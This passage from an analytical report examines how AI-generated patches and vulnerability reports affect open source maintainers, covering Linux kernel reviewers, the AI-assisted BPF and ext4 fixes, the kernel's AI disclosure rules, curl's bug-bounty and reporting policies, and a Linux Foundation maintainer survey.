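The kernel's list of maintainers also names reviewers, who receive and comment on the patches for an area but don't decide whether to accept them. Stoakes wrote that he no longer had the "bandwidth" to review code outside the areas he maintained, because so many AI-generated patch series were coming in. He apologized and said he wanted to make his inbox "a little more manageable".

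Stoakes did not step down as a maintainer, though some headlines overstated what happened. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* and TechPowerUp's *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down*, published a day apart, are both about Stoakes and the same four patches. Read together, the headlines might seem to describe a reviewer and a maintainer who both left.

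Stoakes told colleagues that AI slop, meaning poor patches, was now "pretty much half of what I see, if not more". Only months earlier, he had seen it occasionally. His figure is an impression, but it is close to Kicinski's estimate for networking patches, which also included correct but low-priority changes.

Stoakes doesn't object to AI as such. He used a language model to find out why the kernel took so long to build, and the resulting changes made one common type of full build up to 36% faster and small rebuilds up to about 70% faster. The model's code was poor and needed a lot of work, according to Linux Magazine's *AI Fixes Linux Bottlenecks Using “Hideous” Code*. He wants others to do that work on their own patches before sending them.

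LWN's *Two LLM-assisted memory-management patch sets* explains that most patches written with the help of language models come from people the kernel developers had never heard of. In March Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation and writes for LWN, described a newcomer who had sent many machine-generated patches for the memory-management documentation. More than a week after the patches arrived, nobody had answered the reviewers' sharp questions. Corbet remarked that somebody who had written that many pages by hand would once have cared enough to defend them. He said he was beginning to feel the stress that people had long predicted for maintainers.

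When the sender of a patch disappears after the first question, the project loses more than the hour or two that went into the review. Reviewers put up with weak patches from beginners partly because some beginners improve and eventually review patches themselves. In these cases nobody has learned anything, and the project is no closer to having another reviewer.

Reviewers also have no reliable way to separate out AI-generated patches. The project dropped its requirement to label them in October, according to *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026). Goodtech considers the lack of a required label a weakness in how the project is run. A label might have helped Stoakes sort his inbox, but careless senders are the least likely to use one.

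### Too few reviewers

AI-generated patches were only one reason Stoakes cut back. The Tom's Hardware headline also mentions a shortage of people, and memory management was already losing its most experienced maintainer. On 21 April, Morton told colleagues that he intended to begin stepping away from the subsystem, which he had maintained since before it was considered a subsystem. Developers met at a conference soon afterwards and discussed how to replace him, and LWN's *A new era for memory-management maintainership* reported that many questions remained open.

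The amount of code was growing at the same time. Torvalds called the first test version of Linux 7.4 the largest ever. Two days before Stoakes's announcement, though, he wrote in *Linux 7.4-rc2* (Torvalds, 2026) that the number of AI-driven fixes might be starting to fall.

Two of the remaining reviewers, Mike Rapoport and David Hildenbrand, supported Stoakes's decision, and several developers agreed that the workload was no longer sustainable. When a reviewer withdraws, the others have to review more patches, or patches wait longer or are merged with less scrutiny. Less scrutiny would be worrying here because every Linux machine runs the core memory-management code, and a mistake there can do far more damage than one in vme_user.

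Kernel developers were talking about exhaustion long before AI reports began arriving in large numbers. In LWN's *Reducing kernel-maintainer burnout* (2023), readers debated how long a maintainer needs to get away from work completely, and one suggested at least a week, preferably two. Automated tools were also already creating work for maintainers. Lougher, who appears as Phillip L. (2025) in the SquashFS mailing list archive, spent most of a Sunday in April 2025 on a report from the fuzzing service syzbot. The failure was unrelated to damaged SquashFS images and occurred before the kernel had read any SquashFS data.

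That report is a problem for Donaldson's proposal because it came with a reproducer. The reproducer was generated by a program, hard to read and full of misleading details, and it didn't trigger the bug reliably. Verification shows that something is wrong, but a maintainer can still spend a day working out what it is and whose code caused it.

### What closing unverified reports would have changed

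Closing unverified bug reports would have done almost nothing for Stoakes, because he was complaining about patches. Donaldson's other measure, blocking repeat offenders, is more relevant to Stoakes's complaint. But Stoakes had warned in July that a thousand sloppy contributions kill a project when two or three people have to deal with them, and blocking repeat offenders wouldn't help if each bad patch came from a different person. Kroah-Hartman's ban on AI-generated patches in staging addresses this more directly, although a ban in memory management would also have ruled out careful work like the build improvements.

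Lougher would have gained a little more from Donaldson's rule, because he could have closed any of the original reports that nobody had verified. He might have had less work that autumn, but he might also never have reread his code, and SquashFS would still have the flaws he found. The rule would not have stopped Sashiko's comments, Morton's review or Laight's objections. Lougher threatened to resign in reply to Morton, so once he had decided to send the patches, a rule aimed at strangers would probably not have prevented the threat.

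### Stepping back and leaving

Lougher still maintains SquashFS, and Stoakes still maintains his own areas. Other maintainers' departures don't support Donaldson's prediction unless they have a stated connection to AI. In December 2025, Rothwell (2025) announced in *linux-next* that he would hand that tree over to Mark Brown in January, after what he called "a long but mostly interesting task". Projects as old as Linux lose long-serving people every year, and Morton's gradual withdrawal from memory management may be part of that normal turnover.

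This is weak evidence against Donaldson, though, because his prediction mainly concerned volunteers on small projects. Stoakes could give up part of his work because other reviewers remained. The only maintainer of a music player can't hand half of the patches to someone else, so cutting back may mean that nobody reviews anything.

The public record also overrepresents people who complain. Lougher and Stoakes explained themselves on a mailing list that journalists read. A developer who answers fewer e-mails each month leaves no such message, nor does a capable programmer who sees the state of the list and decides not to volunteer as a reviewer.

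## AI-written fixes: BPF and ext4

Stoakes and Lougher had to deal with other people's AI output, but maintainers can also run a language model on their own code before strangers do. The best evidence so far that developers can deal with AI-found bugs by using more AI came from two parts of the kernel, BPF and ext4, in November 2026.

Closing a report, as Donaldson recommends, doesn't fix the bug. If the bug is real, the next person who gives the same code to the same model may well find it again and send the maintainer another report. Fixing the bug prevents those repeat reports. Maintainers who search their own code with a model also avoid the back-and-forth with a stranger, and they usually know whether a bug matters. The model can then draft a fix and a test. If today's models can find only a limited number of bugs in the kernel, the reports should dwindle once developers have fixed most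 of those bugs.

This works only if developers fix bugs faster than other people report new ones, and if checking the fixes takes less time than answering the reports would have.

### Fixes and reports in BPF

BPF, short for Berkeley Packet Filter, lets people run small programs inside the kernel, for instance to count network packets or block suspicious ones. A mistake inside the kernel can crash the whole machine, so a component called the verifier checks each program before it runs and rejects it if it might be unsafe. A bug in the verifier can allow a dangerous program to run.

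Announcing Linux 7.4-rc2 on 8 November, Torvalds wrote that AI fixes had driven much of the new version. He said he would probably stop repeating this, since people could take it for granted. He passed on a claim by BPF maintainer Alexei Starovoitov that BPF fixes were now coming in faster than new reports. Torvalds said this "sounds lovely if true" and called it a sign that the situation might be starting to improve, though he thought most other areas hadn't reached that point.

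Starovoitov gave no figures for fixes or reports. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) suggested that the BPF developers could be starting to work through their backlog. Suppose they have 300 open reports, and each week they receive 50 new ones and make 60 fixes. If every fix settles one report, the backlog shrinks by ten a week and is gone in 30 weeks. But if 20 of those fixes are for bugs the developers found themselves, only 40 reports are settled and the backlog grows by ten a week, even though fixes outnumber new reports. Duplicate reports have the opposite effect, because one fix can settle several of them. Starovoitov's claim is encouraging, but it could be true whether the backlog is shrinking or growing.

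Tom's Hardware went further in the headline of *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*, stating that AI-written fixes alone outnumbered the reports. Torvalds compared the reports with all BPF fixes and didn't identify which patches came from AI.

The list of changes attached to his announcement shows how much work was going into BPF. It credits Starovoitov with 40 patches, 12 of which add or repair tests. One patch stops BPF from trusting a stored memory address that another function could have overwritten, and the next adds a test in which a function overwrites such an address. The list doesn't show whether he or a model wrote the patches.

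### How Ts'o produced the ext4 patches

Ext4, one of the most widely used Linux file systems, keeps track of where each file's data is on a disk. A bug in it, including one introduced by a fix, can destroy people's files.

Theodore Ts'o, who maintains ext4, first experimented with AI-written tests. Antipov (2026), in *«Вы вообще понимаете, что делаете?» Торвальдс не оценил ИИ в Linux*, reports that Google's Gemini Pro wrote the tests from a specially prepared prompt, and a person then checked them lightly and made a few corrections. While writing the tests, the model found about two dozen possible bugs in ext4. The developers prepared a separate series of fixes and had a more powerful model check them. Sashiko, the automated reviewer that had exasperated Lougher, found several more problems, which the developers dealt with in later versions.

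Some of the bugs were serious. Some could make ext4 lose data after telling a program that it was safely on the disk. Others could return old contents after a failed attempt to overwrite a file with zeros, make the kernel use memory it had already freed, or leave parts of the kernel waiting for each other forever. A maintainer would want to know about bugs like these, and nobody had to send Ts'o a report about them.

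He sent the work to Torvalds in late November as a pull request (a request to merge a set of changes) for Linux 7.4-rc5. Its 94 patches added 41,197 lines and deleted 621. According to Rudra (2026), in *Linus Torvalds is Angry Again, This Time With ext4 Dev*, Ts'o said that most of the added code was tests to help validate AI-generated patches, and that AI had generated most of the bug fixes.

### What the tests can check

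The tests use KUnit, a framework built into the kernel. Each one runs a small piece of kernel code on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. A test might create a directory containing a.txt, b.txt and c.txt, delete b.txt, and check that the other two files are still there. If an AI-generated patch fixes a memory error but also makes ext4 skip whatever comes after a deleted file, the test fails because c.txt is missing. The sender can therefore find the mistake before involving anyone else. Otherwise, a reviewer would have to notice it by reading the code, and look for it again in the next version of the patch.

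Automated testing helps with the imbalance Donaldson complained about. A model can generate a patch in seconds, but a computer can run hundreds of tests on it without taking up a maintainer's time.

Ts'o reported that his series passed all 579 KUnit tests, both on a standard 64-bit PC system and in a version of Linux that runs as an ordinary program. It also passed checks with analysis tools. The test results are limited evidence that the fixes are correct, because the developers had worked on the fixes and the tests together. Passing shows that the code gives the expected answer in the cases the tests cover.

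The expected answer can be wrong. A model that writes a test by reading the existing code may mistake a bug for the intended behaviour and write a test that requires it. A later fix for the bug would then fail the test. Catching this takes somebody who knows what the code is supposed to do, and a light check of many thousands of lines could easily miss it. In Ts'o's favour, the model can't have copied every mistake into its tests, since it noticed about two dozen possible bugs along the way. Developers can also run each new test on the old code, because a test that passes both before and after a fix doesn't show that the fix does anything.

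Small tests also often miss problems that depend on what else the machine is doing. A file system has to handle a power failure between two writes, disk errors, and two programs changing the same directory at almost the same time. Developers can write larger tests for some of these situations, but they can't cover every combination. Maintainers also can't learn from a test whether a fix was worth making or whether it makes the code harder to understand.

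### Torvalds's objection

Torvalds was angry about the size and timing of the pull request. He had considered rejecting it because more than 41,000 new lines belonged in the merge window, which had closed weeks earlier. He argued that calling something a fix doesn't make it suitable for a release candidate. A fix for an old, subtle bug can introduce new bugs, whether a person or an AI wrote the fix. He told Ts'o to "tell your AI companion to get its act together" and to keep new development on a separate branch.

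Ts'o replied that the tests already had their own branch. He had put them at the end of the pull request so that Torvalds could easily leave them out, and he offered to send the fixes alone and save the tests for the next merge window. Torvalds said he still partly objected but kept everything.

By then Torvalds had resolved some conflicts between the new tests and other changes. Ježek reports in *Ted Ts'o to od Linuse schytal* that Torvalds told Ts'o the result looked obviously correct, but that he hadn't run any of the tests and it could be complete garbage, so he asked Ts'o to check it. This wasn't unusual, since Torvalds relies on maintainers to test what they send him, but it shows that even a very large set of tests saves work only if somebody runs it.

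Torvalds was right that most of the new code could have waited. There was a stronger case for merging the fixes for lost data quickly, especially since people expected 7.4 to be a long-term version. Ts'o's offer to split the request would have addressed most of Torvalds's objection, though it would have separated the fixes from the tests written to check them. The dispute is rather weak evidence against AI-written fixes, because Torvalds would presumably have objected to 41,000 lines from a human at that stage too.

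### Who is responsible for an AI-assisted fix

Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to each patch to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line, because only a human can legally certify this. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, and take full responsibility for it.

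A developer who asks a model to fix a bug should therefore read the patch, test it as the rules for AI-found bugs require, sign it and send it for the usual public review. If the patch later breaks something, kernel developers will want an explanation from the person who signed it.

Torvalds has worked this way himself. In October he published eight patches that let several threads (tasks running in parallel) read the same file without interfering with each other. Rudra (2026) reports in *Linus Torvalds Says He Likes Using AI* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote the code, the test programs and a draft of the description under his direction. Torvalds measured the performance on his own laptop, with some security protections switched off. With eight threads, reads rose from about 10 million a second to between 30 and 33 million. The description listed the known problems, and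 Torvalds set no date for merging the patches. Few of the strangers who send AI-generated patches could direct a model or judge its output as well as he can.

For most of 2026, contributors also had to disclose AI help with an "Assisted-by" line, such as the one Kiguchi used to credit Claude for the vme_user fix. In July, Brauner (2026) shortened the line to "Assisted-by: LLM" in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, arguing that naming the model gave proprietary software companies free advertising and gave developers little or no useful information.

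Some maintainers found the disclosure useful. One wrote on the kernel mailing list that month that it helped them decide how to review a patch and what priority to give it, though they didn't need a formal tag for that. The rule was harder to enforce because, as a participant in a related discussion pointed out, people could deny having used a model and nobody could prove otherwise. Some probably already had in memory management, where Stoakes was reviewing.

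In October Sasha Levin, one of the stable kernel maintainers, proposed dropping the tag. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), about 10% of the 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh release candidate carried the tag. Developers believed actual AI use was much higher. Many contributors didn't know about the rule and others ignored it, so maintainers couldn't tell from a missing tag whether AI had been used. Kroah-Hartman had supported the tag but now wanted to drop it. Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, replied that the project still needed clear expectations about AI, even if some people ignored them.

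Torvalds dismissed restricting tools. He sarcastically suggested also forbidding compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, and making developers prove their understanding by writing those instructions by hand. The maintainers agreed to remove the requirement, although the change hadn't been merged by 16 October. They still want to know how a contributor made a patch. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes an LWN report as saying that contributors should explain this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a series of patches, so the explanation no longer has to be in the kernel's permanent history.

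The new arrangement gives reviewers roughly what they asked for, but it makes AI-written fixes harder to evaluate later. The LPAR post, which is hostile to the kernel's use of AI, complains that nobody will easily be able to tell whether a model introduced a serious defect. The tag was never reliable enough to show this, since careful people were probably more likely to use it. Still, researchers could have compared the tagged fixes with the rest to see which more often needed another fix. They will now have to search old e-mails for the same information.

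### Small fixes and very large releases

Language models seem to be especially good at fixes in error paths. Rudra (2026), in *GKH Deleted a Driver from Linux Kernel*, reports that Torvalds said many of the small fixes in 7.4-rc5 were of this kind and that language models catch such problems well.

An error path is the code that runs when something goes wrong. When somebody adds a disk to a file system, for instance, the kernel may complete several steps before one fails. It then has to undo the earlier steps, or the disk will be left half-added. The 7.4-rc2 change list includes a fix of this kind for Btrfs, another Linux file system, but doesn't indicate whether AI was involved.

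A model can spot these bugs without knowing much about the rest of the kernel, because the step and the missing clean-up are often in the same function. People and ordinary tests often miss them because the failures are rare. A reviewer can usually check the fix quickly, since it is only a few lines long. The gain from each fix may be small, though, if the failure almost never happens.

Many small fixes add up to a large release. Early in the year, Torvalds blamed timing for an unusually big second release candidate. By May, he suspected "more patches than usual - probably due to AI tooling", as quoted in LWN's *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc2* (2026). Later that month, according to TechSpot, the fifth release candidate was much larger than any other in recent memory. In August he thought that 7.2-rc6 was probably the largest sixth candidate in at least several years, and a week later he called the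 heavy flow of fixes the new normal. Antipov (2026) adds in *Линус Торвальдс назвал это «новой нормой»* that AI was then mainly finding the problems, while people checked them and prepared the fixes. In Ts'o's pull request three months later, AI had also written most of the fixes.

The merge window for 7.4 was the largest since at least 2011. The news site Phoronix counted 19,671 changes, 21% more than the previous record of 16,267, set by 7.3. Rudra (2026) reports in *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* that Torvalds gave AI as the main reason and thought the expected long-term support might have played a minor role. He prefers to get AI fixes during the merge window, when there is plenty of time to test them. He also said developers often rewrite the patches AI tools suggest.

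AI's share of this growth is uncertain. TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* counted 615 changes from 292 contributors in that version, but its headline suggests that no one had worked out how many involved AI. Torvalds reads more kernel changes than almost anyone, so his impression matters, but he can't detect undisclosed AI use any better than other maintainers can.

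### Fixes also need reviewers

The main objection to answering AI-found bugs with AI-written fixes is that somebody has to review the fixes. Torvalds said in October that AI was improving the code but that the load on maintainers had become a real problem. A month later, Stoakes gave up part of his reviewing because of the number of AI-generated patches. More patches would not have helped him, even if most were correct.

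If a careful reviewer could read 400 lines an hour, an assumed rate, the code added by Ts'o's pull request would take 103 hours to review, or more than two and a half working weeks. Tests need less scrutiny than the code that handles people's files, because a bad test usually wastes a developer's time rather than destroying data. But somebody will have to maintain them, and developers who deliberately change how ext4 behaves may have to update tests that a model wrote and a person only skimmed.

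AI can also do some of the reviewing. A stronger model and Sashiko both checked the ext4 fixes, and Sashiko found extra problems, which suggests that the second review was worthwhile. Networking patches go through several leading models, which Meta pays for. But an automated reviewer can also create work for a patch's author, as Lougher discovered, and its approval doesn't relieve anyone of responsibility for the code.

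Where reviewers are scarce, people could easily find bugs faster than maintainers can fix them. Suppose a company uses AI to find 5,000 flaws in other people's software and reports them all, and the maintainers have fixed 200, or 4%. Some of the reports might be recent, so the share could still rise. But even if the maintainers had fixed five times as many, 80% of the flaws would remain unfixed.

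BPF and ext4 had an advantage over most projects that receive AI-generated bug reports, because experienced maintainers were working on the fixes themselves. Ts'o could tell which of the model's two dozen suspected bugs were real, and he had the authority to accept the fixes into ext4. An outsider can send the same patches, but the maintainer has to decide whether to trust them. The approach is therefore most promising for maintainers who have the time and money to use good models on their own code, and volunteers who already struggle to read incoming reports are likely to benefit least.

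## Restrictions beyond the kernel: curl and a survey of maintainers

Donaldson addressed his column to open source maintainers in general, and the curl project had tried much of what he recommends long before he wrote it. Daniel Stenberg has led curl, a data-transfer program, for almost thirty years. In May 2026 he repeated the project's usual estimate of perhaps thirty billion installations. The team that handles curl's security reports had only seven members in autumn 2025, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). Stenberg has published figures on those reports for years, so it is easier to judge what worked for curl than for the kernel.

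### How false reports filled the bug bounty

In April 2019 curl started a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security holes. It ran on HackerOne, a website that handles such reports for companies and open source projects. By January 2026 it had uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. In earlier years, somewhat more than 15% of the reports turned out to be vulnerabilities. From the start of 2025 the share fell below 5%, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). He blamed AI slop, here meaning false reports, but also worse work by humans, and reporters who exaggerated their findings and rarely helped fix anything.

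This measure is stricter than the estimated share of real reports for the kernel, because it doesn't count reports of ordinary bugs as valid. Stenberg wrote in September 2025 that the team quickly dismissed most reports. Three or four arrived each week, and assessing one usually involved several people and took anywhere from hours to several days. Because fewer than 5% of reports identified a real vulnerability, the team could expect at most one every five weeks.

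Stenberg's slides for a talk in October 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, list the errors in one false report. It blamed a crash on a function that curl doesn't have, and the crash doesn't happen. The report also included a made-up session from gdb, a tool for examining a program while it runs, and made-up contents of the processor's registers.

A curl developer could quickly discover this by searching the code for the function's name. The invented debugger session is more worrying for Donaldson's proposal because it made the report look verified.

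### Bans, ridicule and the end of payment

In May 2025 Stenberg threatened to ban anyone who submitted AI slop. The reports kept coming, according to It's FOSS's *cURL Gets Rid of Its Bug Bounty Program Over AI Slop Overrun* (2026). By January the project was immediately banning the people who submitted them and publicly ridiculing them, which is harsher than anything in Donaldson's column.

Most of curl's reports come from first-time reporters, according to Stenberg's *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026), so blocking people was unlikely to stop the bad ones. A ban only prevents further reports from the same account, and many of these people may never have planned to send another. Ridicule could discourage others, but only if they follow curl closely enough to hear about it.

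On 31 January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports, to remove the incentive to make things up. It also left HackerOne and asked people to report through GitHub, the website that hosts its code. Stenberg rejected a popular suggestion to charge reporters a small entry fee. Collecting money from people worldwide would have created more work, including refunds and complaints, and the fee would have kept out some people with real findings.

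Stenberg suspected that money was a big part of the problem, but his own post includes evidence against this, from HackerOne's comparison of curl with other open source projects. Reports to curl rose sharply over the year, while those to Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties, stayed mostly flat or fell slightly. Money alone therefore can't explain why curl fared worse, and Stenberg left the question open.

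### Why the false reports stopped

In March 2026 curl went back to HackerOne because GitHub's reporting system wasn't good enough, but it didn't bring back the rewards. From then on false reports were no longer a problem. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to about 15 or 16%, while the number of reports had doubled.

When somebody asked what the project had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The timing supports him, since Kroah-Hartman noticed the same shift in reports to the kernel in late February. Stenberg also asked other projects on Mastodon, and people from Firefox, git, Python, Wireshark and many others saw the same trend. He called the poll unscientific, but the end of curl's bounty can't explain an improvement across all these projects.

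Ending the bounty may have deterred a few people who only wanted money, but it didn't reduce the number of reports. Stenberg had acknowledged in January that it might not. By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, double the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, according to passages that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*. Stenberg's wife had for the first time voiced concern about his working hours.

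At seven reports a week with 15% confirmed, curl would get about one real vulnerability a week, at least five times as many as before. The team's time on reports was much better spent, but it had less time left for anything else. Stenberg explains in his October slides that better reports take longer to process, because somebody has to understand each one and decide whether the problem is a vulnerability. Donaldson's rule would have helped curl most in 2025. By spring 2026, it would have let through most of the reports that were wearing out curl's maintainers.

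### A month without vulnerability reports

In June the curl project went further and announced in *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026) that it would not accept any vulnerability reports in July. HackerOne submissions would reopen on 3 August, and the team would ignore security reports sent by e-mail. The public bug tracker stayed open, and customers with paid support contracts kept full service.

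The pause went well, according to Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026). One person wrote to his private address anyway, and he ignored the message. Within a few days the maintainers felt relieved and returned to features and documentation they had neglected. This is close to what Donaldson wants for the volunteer who writes code after dinner. Several other projects also took time off.

The rules for organizations that issue CVEs, including curl, require an answer within 72 hours for some critical flaws. Stenberg decided to risk missing that deadline, and no such flaw came up. Companies that depend on curl could have bought a support contract to keep a line of contact open during July, but none did, and he concluded that they weren't worried either.

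Stenberg had expected a flood of saved-up reports in August. He wrote in his weekly e-mail of 8 August 2026 that the first arrived within 30 minutes of reopening, but only seven came that week, one of them a confirmed low-severity vulnerability. He is also on the security teams of other projects that took no break, and their reports hardly slowed in July, so a general lull can't explain the quiet week at curl.

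The pause is the best evidence in favour of refusing reports, but it was short and curl may have been lucky. Stenberg wrote that he didn't yet know whether attackers had gained anything, though he would be surprised if they had. Two months later, curl brought forward a release because of one reported flaw. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, rated it HIGH, the second most serious of curl's four levels. The project had published only two others at that level since 2021. If the report had come in early July, it would probably have gone unread for about a month.

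### What AI tools found in curl

Anthropic found the HIGH flaw, according to Stenberg's weekly e-mail of 14 November 2026. Most of the other AI discoveries were less serious, but there were many of them. In May the project estimated that it might publish 55 CVEs in 2026. By 18 September it had published 45 and had at least 20 more waiting, according to that day's weekly e-mail. It published another 24 with the October release. With the 19 that were pending on 5 December, the total for the year would be 88.

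The security company Aisle, which searches code with its own AI tools, found 35 published curl vulnerabilities over about a year, more than any other group or person ever has. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg credits the skilled people who back up the findings, and notes that Aisle's staff have contributed several dozen changes to curl. In September Aisle also sent 160 bugs, many with patches, and deliberately didn't label them as vulnerabilities, which makes genuine reports much less of a burden on maintainers. According to Stenberg's weekly e-mail of 25 September 2026, the maintainers agreed that most of the bugs were genuine and were fixing them in whatever order they liked, with no deadline.

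Even specialists often get this label wrong. In June an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl and listed 22 issues. A week later, the curl project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's weekly e-mail of 12 June 2026.

The most detailed breakdown covers reports from Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a free service that curl joined in October. On 5 November, the service sent one e-mail reporting 45 vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five of them, all of low severity. Another 36 were bugs but not vulnerabilities, and three were not bugs. The last was completely wrong, because its suggested fix would have replaced correct code with a version containing the vulnerability it described.

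The 45 findings came with reproducers, and only four (9%) were false alarms. Stenberg called the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to claim vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of the batch, compared with about 43% of curl's reports earlier in the year, although curl had become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability. He added that AI tools tend to find problems no user has run into, and that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

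### Minor flaws in public

In mid-October curl was receiving about ten new reports a day. Stenberg (2026) explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the key maintainers all felt overloaded, and the project decided to handle less serious vulnerabilities in public. Since 26 October, reporters have had to post anything of LOW or MEDIUM severity on GitHub, and only HIGH and CRITICAL reports stay private. Over the previous few years, more than 90% of submissions had been below HIGH.

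Unlike the kernel's public rule for AI-found bugs, this policy makes an exception for the worst flaws. It relies on reporters to judge severity, which they do badly. Stenberg argued, however, that they almost never understate a problem. Reporters who are unsure can still start on HackerOne. He admitted that the policy gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws.

The team had also discussed dismissing every LOW-severity report but couldn't, because reporters can appeal, and if curl refuses a CVE for a true vulnerability, another organization will issue one. The maintainers have instead become stricter about combinations of settings that no real program would use.

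Publishing reports lets more people share the work, though it doesn't reduce the work on each one. In the week to 21 November, curl received eight reports, none of which described a real vulnerability. Stenberg wrote in his weekly e-mail of that date that having them on GitHub already was convenient, because the team could simply relabel them as bugs. Volunteers were picking up such bugs and submitting fixes. This relieves the team only partly. On 5 December, Stenberg reported that the team had put off another 25 low-severity findings from Anthropic until after curl's next release.

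Stenberg no longer calls most AI-generated reports slop, because they are typically accurate, though far too long. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he answers people who tell him to disregard them by arguing that ignoring a real vulnerability because an AI found it would leave curl's users exposed, and that some of the maintainers also sell support to customers who expect secure releases. He adds that curl received hundreds of vulnerability reports in the previous few months, and that AI played some part in every one.

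### What each restriction acts on

Donaldson presents closing reports and blocking people as parts of one tougher attitude, but different restrictions address different problems. The table includes kernel measures from earlier sections where they are the better-documented example.

| Measure | What it acts on | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing payment | The motive for inventing reports | curl, from 31 January 2026 | False reports nearly ended, probably because tools improved, but total volume doubled |
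| Requiring disclosure of AI use | What reviewers know about a patch | Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" line | Many people ignored it, and maintainers agreed in October to drop it |
| Requiring a reproducer | False reports | Linux kernel's reporting rules | No published figures on the effect |
| Refusing or ignoring reports | Every report, true or false | curl, July 2026 | Rested maintainers, no known harm, no backlog in August |
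| Blocking accounts | People who would send more | curl, from 2025 | False reports continued through 2025 |
| Banning AI-generated patches | Patches, good and bad | Linux staging area, from August 2026 | Bug reports could continue as before |
| Limiting submissions per person | Volume from each contributor | curl, from October 2026 | A record year for contributors, and more reviewing for Stenberg |

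Requiring a reproducer comes closest to Donaldson's test of verification. Stenberg wrote in October that producing one used to be a really complicated part of a reporter's work but now takes "just a prompt or two" with AI. The requirement still exposes an invented crash if somebody runs the code, but it does little to stop reports of real but trivial bugs, as Anthropic's 45 findings show.

The last measure in the table concerns pull requests, the GitHub equivalent of kernel patches. In January Stenberg said they were no trouble, because about 200 automatic checks ran on each one before a person had to look at it. By October, AI-assisted pull requests had increased steeply. Some came with long generated explanations, and he suspected their senders didn't understand their own changes. According to Stenberg's weekly e-mail of 24 October 2026, curl responded by limiting each contributor to two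 open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI.

This limit has an advantage over blocking, because nobody has to decide who is an offender. A beginner can finish two changes properly and then send more. But as with the kernel's one-report rule, many different people can still send bad work.

Under its vulnerability disclosure policy, the curl project explains every rejection rather than closing reports without an answer. It also publishes all reports, valid or not, once it has dealt with them. The project asks people to write briefly and in their own voice instead of pasting in long AI-generated explanations. Explaining a rejection takes time, but publishing the explanation can help others avoid the same mistake.

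### The Linux Foundation survey

One project's experience can't show how common these problems are. The broadest recent evidence is a survey by the research arm of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports Linux and other open source projects. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, sponsored the survey. Rudra (2026) describes the results in *Red Hat Funded a Report That Estimates 25% of PRs Are AI Slop*.

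The researchers questioned 234 contributors and maintainers, recruited through the foundation's newsletters and social media accounts and through partners, including Red Hat. Only 111 of them estimated what share of incoming pull requests was low-quality AI slop, and nobody counted any pull requests. The estimates averaged about 25% overall and 31% on large projects (those with more than 50 contributors).

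It also isn't entirely clear what the maintainers were estimating. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes the same figure as the share that was "low quality or AI-generated", which would include good changes written with AI and bad ones written without it. The survey is useful evidence of what maintainers believe is happening, mainly to code changes, but much weaker evidence about the false and trivial security reports that Donaldson complains of.

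Of the 119 people who answered, 35% said their project had a formal policy permitting AI contributions, and 10% said it banned them. Another 23% said their project planned to write a policy, and 32% said it had no policy and no plans for one. The 10% is about twelve people, some of whom may work on the same project. The sample wasn't random, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points on the 35% figure.

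Burnout was the top concern among maintainers of large projects, at 63%, followed by the quality of contributions at 60%, but the sample is so small that their order could easily be chance. Of these maintainers, 64% said reviews now took longer. This result is more informative, and it fits Stoakes's reasons for giving up some of his reviewing in memory management.

### Whether small projects suffer most

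In the survey, maintainers of large projects reported more slop, faster growth in contributions and more trouble with slow reviews, which doesn't support Donaldson's view that small projects are affected most. Of these maintainers, 69% had seen contributions increase, compared with 59% of all maintainers. Zorz points out that people on smaller projects still worried most about code quality, not burnout.

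It doesn't refute him, though. The small-project category includes everything up to 50 contributors, so a clipboard manager with one author is in the same group as a project with forty regular developers. Percentages also don't show how much work falls on each person. Suppose a large project gets 300 pull requests a month, 31% of them slop, and has 20 reviewers. Each reviewer deals with four or five bad ones. A lone maintainer who gets 30, with 20% slop, deals with six. Somebody who maintains a music player after work is also less likely to read Linux Foundation newsletters than somebody paid to work on a large project, and a maintainer who has already given up is even less likely to read them.

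The experience of curl suggests that famous programs with small teams may be worst off. Finding a vulnerability in curl builds a reporter's reputation, and the flaw can affect billions of devices, so curl attracts professional companies as well as beginners. Hardly anyone gains much from a CVE in a clipboard manager, so Donaldson's volunteer may get fewer reports than Donaldson imagines, but even a few could use up all of the volunteer's time.

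A volunteer who maintains a little-used program for fun also has more freedom to ignore reports. Open source software typically comes with no guarantees, and Stenberg answered every report partly because of curl's reputation and its paying customers. The volunteer has neither concern and can take July off. Users would have to accept the risk, but they would also be worse off if the only maintainer quit.

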